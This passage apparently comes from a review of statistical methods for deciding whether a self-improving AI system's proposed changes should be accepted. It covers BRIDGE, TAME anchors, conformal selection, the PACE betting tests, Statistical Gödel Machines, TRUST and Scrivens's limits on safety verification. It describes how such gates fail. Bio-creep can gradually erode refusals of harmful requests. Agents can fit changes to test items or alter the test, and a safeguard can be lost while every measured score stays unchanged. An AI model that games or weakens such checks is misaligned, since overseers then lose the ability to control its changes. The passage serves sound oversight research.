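Suppose μ is −2 points, s is 2 and e is 4. The threshold is then 2 × 16/4 = 8 points. A rule that accepts any measured gain would accept 33% of proposals, and those would lower performance by 1.0 point on average. The 8-point rule accepts 1.3% of proposals, and those raise performance by 0.3 points on average. About 16% of all proposals would raise performance, but the 8-point rule rejects 95% of those.

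Most of that loss comes from the noisy test. With 16 times as many test items, e falls to 1 and the threshold falls to half a point. The rule then accepts 13% of proposals, with an average gain of 0.9 points, and the expected improvement per proposal is 30 times as large.

The developer has to estimate μ and s, which can change during a run. A threshold based on late rewrites would reject too many of the more helpful early ones. This may be one reason stricter rules did not improve whole runs in Hu and Tang's experiments.

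### Choosing and judging on different data

In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) ran the largest test so far of a stricter rule, using conventional classifiers for tabular data. For most tasks, the possible updates were 173 variants of the current model, with different decision thresholds or mixtures of models. The usual rule picks the variant that does best on the validation data and accepts it if it beats the current model on those same data.

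BRIDGE instead works as follows:

1. Cross-fit the validation data in three parts, choosing the best variant on two and measuring its gain on the third each time.
2. Pool the results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies.
3. Accept an update only if the gain is more than half a point in at least 95% of the resamples.
4. If the gate accepts, choose the final variant again using all the validation data.

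Sunaryono counted an accepted update as a false improvement if it did no better than the old model on separate data. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

| Data | Usual rule | BRIDGE | Average gain per accepted update, relative to the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% | 2.5 times |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% | 2.1 times |
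| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% | 1.8 times |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% | 2.1 times |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% | 3.1 times |

Under the usual rule, most false improvements had tiny measured gains. Among accepted updates with measured gains of at most half a point, 38% to 64% were false improvements. At most 4% were false improvements when the measured gain was above 2 points, and none of the 726 updates with measured gains above 5 points was a false improvement.

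BRIDGE also rejects real improvements. On the synthetic tasks, the published rates imply that it accepted between 30% and 44% as many updates as the usual rule, and so rejected roughly half of the real improvements. Most of the rejected improvements must have been small, because the updates it accepted still delivered between 60% and 90% of the total gain.

Separating choice from judgment seems to matter more than the details of BRIDGE, since other rules that did so had false-improvement rates between 0% and 3%. The lower limit in step 3 is not a true confidence bound, because the resampling doesn't repeat the choice of variant, and the variant chosen in step 4 can differ from those the gate evaluated. The evidence for BRIDGE is therefore its low error rate in these tests. The tests were not all equally independent. Eighteen of the supporting datasets had helped to develop the method, and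 the clinical test repeated an earlier test that, with fewer trials, had failed Sunaryono's criterion. Each trial also involved a single decision, so the tests don't show what happens when one update builds on another.

### How small losses add up

A series of approvals can make a product worse even if each approval looks reasonable. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It became a practical concern for software in 2019, when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved machine-learning devices under a plan agreed in advance.

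Suppose a manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that each update is at most 2 points worse than the current version, and the comparison has a standard error of 1 point. An update that is truly half a point worse passes 44% of the time. After 20 such proposals, the device will have lost 4.4 points on average, more than twice the permitted margin. If the manufacturer instead had to compare each update with the original version, then once four such updates had been accepted, a fifth would pass less than 2% of the time.

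*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies. Two policies that controlled the error rate over the whole series of modifications limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such control works only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely for a device that hospitals use for years.

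Self-improving agents can likewise get worse at one category of tasks while their average score rises. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) describes an acceptance rule by four settings: the tolerance for losses in each category, the anchor (the version that each category's score is compared with), the margin by which the average must improve, and the evaluation data.

An acceptance rule might have two categories, a tolerance of 5 points and a margin of 1 point. A change that lowers refusals of harmful requests by 5 points and raises the coding score by 7 improves the average by 1 point, so it passes if the anchor is the current version. Fourteen such changes in a row would lower refusals by 70 points. If the anchor is the starting version, the second change fails.

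Hamm and Zhang prove that when the starting version is the anchor, no category ever falls below its starting level by more than the tolerance plus twice the estimation error. If the anchor is the best score so far in each category, the same limit applies to losses from the best level. In 30 runs in which a language model edited prompts, 13 runs without an anchor had a large loss in a category. These losses all occurred at intermediate versions, and none was visible at the final version. No run with either fixed anchor had such a loss.

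The proof needs far more data than those runs used. Its formula requires about 2,400 new items per category for every decision to keep the estimation error within 5 points, with 95% confidence, for ten categories over 100 decisions. The same items can be reused for several decisions if the agent learns only whether each change passed. The guarantee covers only measured categories, so it doesn't protect against the loss of a spare safeguard that leaves every score unchanged.

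### Limiting the share of bad items in a batch

The conformal thresholds for safety monitors limited how many harmless items the monitors flagged. A related method, conformal selection, limits the share of bad items among those a gate accepts. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe using it to pick which language model answers can go straight to users and send the rest to human experts.

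The developer needs n answers that people have already checked, plus scores for these and for the m new answers. At any cut-off, the estimated share of bad answers among those accepted is

(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + bad checked answers above the cut-off) / (new answers above the cut-off)

The method raises the cut-off from the bottom and stops as soon as the estimate is within the target. Suppose there are 1,000 checked answers and 500 new ones, and that 30 bad checked answers and 200 new answers are above a cut-off. The estimate is then (500/1001) × 31/200, or 7.7%, which meets a target of 10%. The first factor adjusts for the different numbers of checked and new answers.

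The guarantee holds for any scoring model, as long as the checked and new answers come from the same source and the developer fixes the procedure in advance. A poor model just results in fewer accepted answers. ACS relaxes the second condition by letting the developer change the ranking during the process, using only answers the method has already ruled out. With n checked answers, the estimate can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target requires at least 99.

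The guarantee is an average over many batches, and a batch with no accepted answers counts as having no bad ones, which matters when batches are small. When a single model is tested for release, the method limits the chance that the model is bad and passes, but not the chance that it is bad given that it passed. If every candidate were bad, every accepted one would be bad too, and the guarantee would still hold because the method would rarely accept anything.

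### Error budgets for a long run

An agent that tests changes one at a time doesn't know how many tests it will run, and it may want to stop a test early when the result looks clear. An ordinary significance test isn't valid if the agent stops it this way, because an agent that keeps checking will eventually see a significant result by luck.

*PACE* avoids the problem with an anytime-valid test that treats evidence as winnings in a fair game. The test starts with a stake of 1 and ignores tasks on which the old and new versions do equally well. On each remaining task, it bets half of its current stake on the new version, so the stake grows by half after a win and shrinks by half after a loss. If the change doesn't help, the stake can't grow on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore accept the change whenever the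 stake reaches 20, no matter how many times it has checked the results.

Eight wins in a row are enough to accept the new version, and each loss takes about 1.7 extra wins to offset. With bets this large, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, so the test will usually reject a smaller improvement however long it runs. With smaller bets, the test would detect such an improvement, but more slowly.

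ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts. When one large real improvement was available, the betting test accepted only that change, while 30% to 42% of the changes accepted under the usual rule were false improvements. An ordinary paired test of fixed length did as well as the betting test in this case. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the usual rule gained all 18 and the betting test gained 14. When no improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

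The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 200 useless changes, the test may accept as many as ten of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of accepting even one useless change over the whole run. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test and divides a total error budget δ among the tests, for example by giving the k-th test a level of

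δ / (k × (k + 1))

These levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth has a level of 0.045%. With the half-stake bets described above, the tenth change would need 19 wins in a row to be accepted.

In one run, Wu and colleagues used the method to train an image classifier. The gate accepted the first proposed change, which gained 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation images. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on the data used to choose it but nothing on the confirmation images.

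In simulations, the stricter guarantee led the gate to reject more real improvements. In one set, about 18 of the 40 proposals in each run were real but mostly small improvements. A gate that tested every change at the 5% level accepted an average of 1.3 of these improvements per run, while the gate with a total error budget accepted 0.3. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference. By the tenth test under the budget, a change with a gain of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 had a 5% chance of passing, compared with 29% at a constant 5% level. Under that budget, no other test with the same 512 observations could have raised the chance above 15%.

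A developer who can tolerate a few bad changes might prefer to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a method called TRUST. Its error budget grows as the gate accepts more changes, because one bad change is then a smaller share of the total. With a 10% limit and 20 rounds, the default significance level is 0.5% for the first test and 2.5% once the gate has accepted four changes. A language model can shift some of the budget towards more promising proposals before the test begins.

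Across three benchmarks and two language models, TRUST reduced the average share of accepted changes that did not help from 45.6% to 2.8%. It also ended with higher scores than the stricter statistical rules in the comparison. Its formal guarantee is weaker than those results, because it counts a change as bad only if the loss reaches a set tolerance. Each change is compared with the current version, so a series of losses just below the tolerance could add up, a problem called bio-creep, without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also counts all bad changes equally, which is a serious limitation if one could remove a safeguard.

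| Method | What it limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal selection | Average share of bad items among those accepted | Checked and new items come from the same source |
| PACE | Chance of accepting any one useless change | The search has not fitted the change to the test items |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of ever accepting a useless change | Valid new evidence for each change, and a test the agent cannot alter |
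| TRUST | Average share of accepted changes with a loss above the tolerance | Reusing test items inflates scores by no more than a set amount |
| TAME with a fixed anchor | Largest loss in any measured category at any time | The agent has not seen the test items |

### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting changes?

A total error budget makes each test stricter than the last. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that, for most schedules, the gate must eventually stop accepting anything. In this argument, a gate that runs forever has to meet two requirements. Its false-acceptance rates, meaning the chances of accepting an unsafe change at each step, must add up to a finite total, and its chances of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity so that improvement never ends.

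The main premise is that safe and unsafe changes overlap: any kind of evidence that a safe change can produce, an unsafe one can produce too. Under this premise and a limit on how strongly the evidence can favour safety, a standard inequality (Hölder's) gives

chance of accepting a safe change ≤ C × (chance of accepting an unsafe change)^β

where C and β are constants and β is below 1. If the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and the evidence is limited strongly enough that p × β also exceeds 1, the right-hand side has a finite total. The gate then accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average.

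Suppose the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two normal curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can accept at most 9% of safe ones. If it accepts one in every million unsafe changes, it can accept at most 87 in every million safe ones.

Scrivens concedes an exception for rates that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n × (log n)²). With the example's normal curves, this schedule meets both requirements, though the number of accepted changes grows very slowly. Whether meeting both is strictly impossible therefore depends on the schedule, and the practical claim is that the number of accepted changes stays low over any realistic number of steps.

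A more important objection is that the argument holds the evidence per test fixed, but a developer can use longer tests as the run goes on. Suppose the safe changes differ from the unsafe ones by at least a fixed amount, test errors are normal, and the permitted false-acceptance rate falls as 1/n². The millionth test then needs about 18 times as many items as a test at the 5% level to have the same 50% chance of accepting a safe change. Scrivens's extension to changing distributions doesn't cover this case, because it still puts a fixed limit on how well the evidence separates safe from unsafe changes. Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result, that acceptances eventually stop if the budget is finite and the evidence from each test has a fixed limit. They state that lifetime error control does not by itself imply stagnation.

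Scrivens proposes to escape the limit by verification. The developer starts with a model known to be safe by some margin m and finds an upper bound L on how fast its behaviour can change as its parameters change. Any model within distance m/L of the original is then also safe, and the gate can accept it with no risk of error. When the model reaches the edge of this region, the developer verifies it again and draws a new region around it.

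The escape works by dropping the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap. The region around the original model contains only safe changes, so a classifier that used distance from the original as its evidence could also accept safe changes without error. The escape therefore requires a proven safe region, but it can use either a classifier or a verifier.

The experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) are less favourable to verification than the headline results suggest. On a controller with 240 parameters, eighteen classifiers failed the two requirements and the verifier made no errors, but the verifier was tested on changes about 30 times smaller. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the size the classifiers were tested on. In a harder robot-arm task, one of five runs had 6 false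 acceptances in 400 checks, although the guarantee was meant to allow none.

For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens had to estimate L instead of proving it. Scrivens verified the model repeatedly by running ten adversarial prompts, and it passed every time. Even if those prompts were a random sample of real attacks, ten clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. When Scrivens used 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the final model did not pass. This kind of verification still depends on a noisy acceptance test each time it starts a new region.

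A full proof of improvement for every possible change is also impossible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that if proposed programs can refer to the gate that evaluates them, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A gate with a fixed computation limit and a finite list of proposals can do this, but only for the score it can compute within that limit, and that score can rise in every round while the true score falls.

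Longer tests avoid some of these problems but require more resources in every round. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools can reliably improve.
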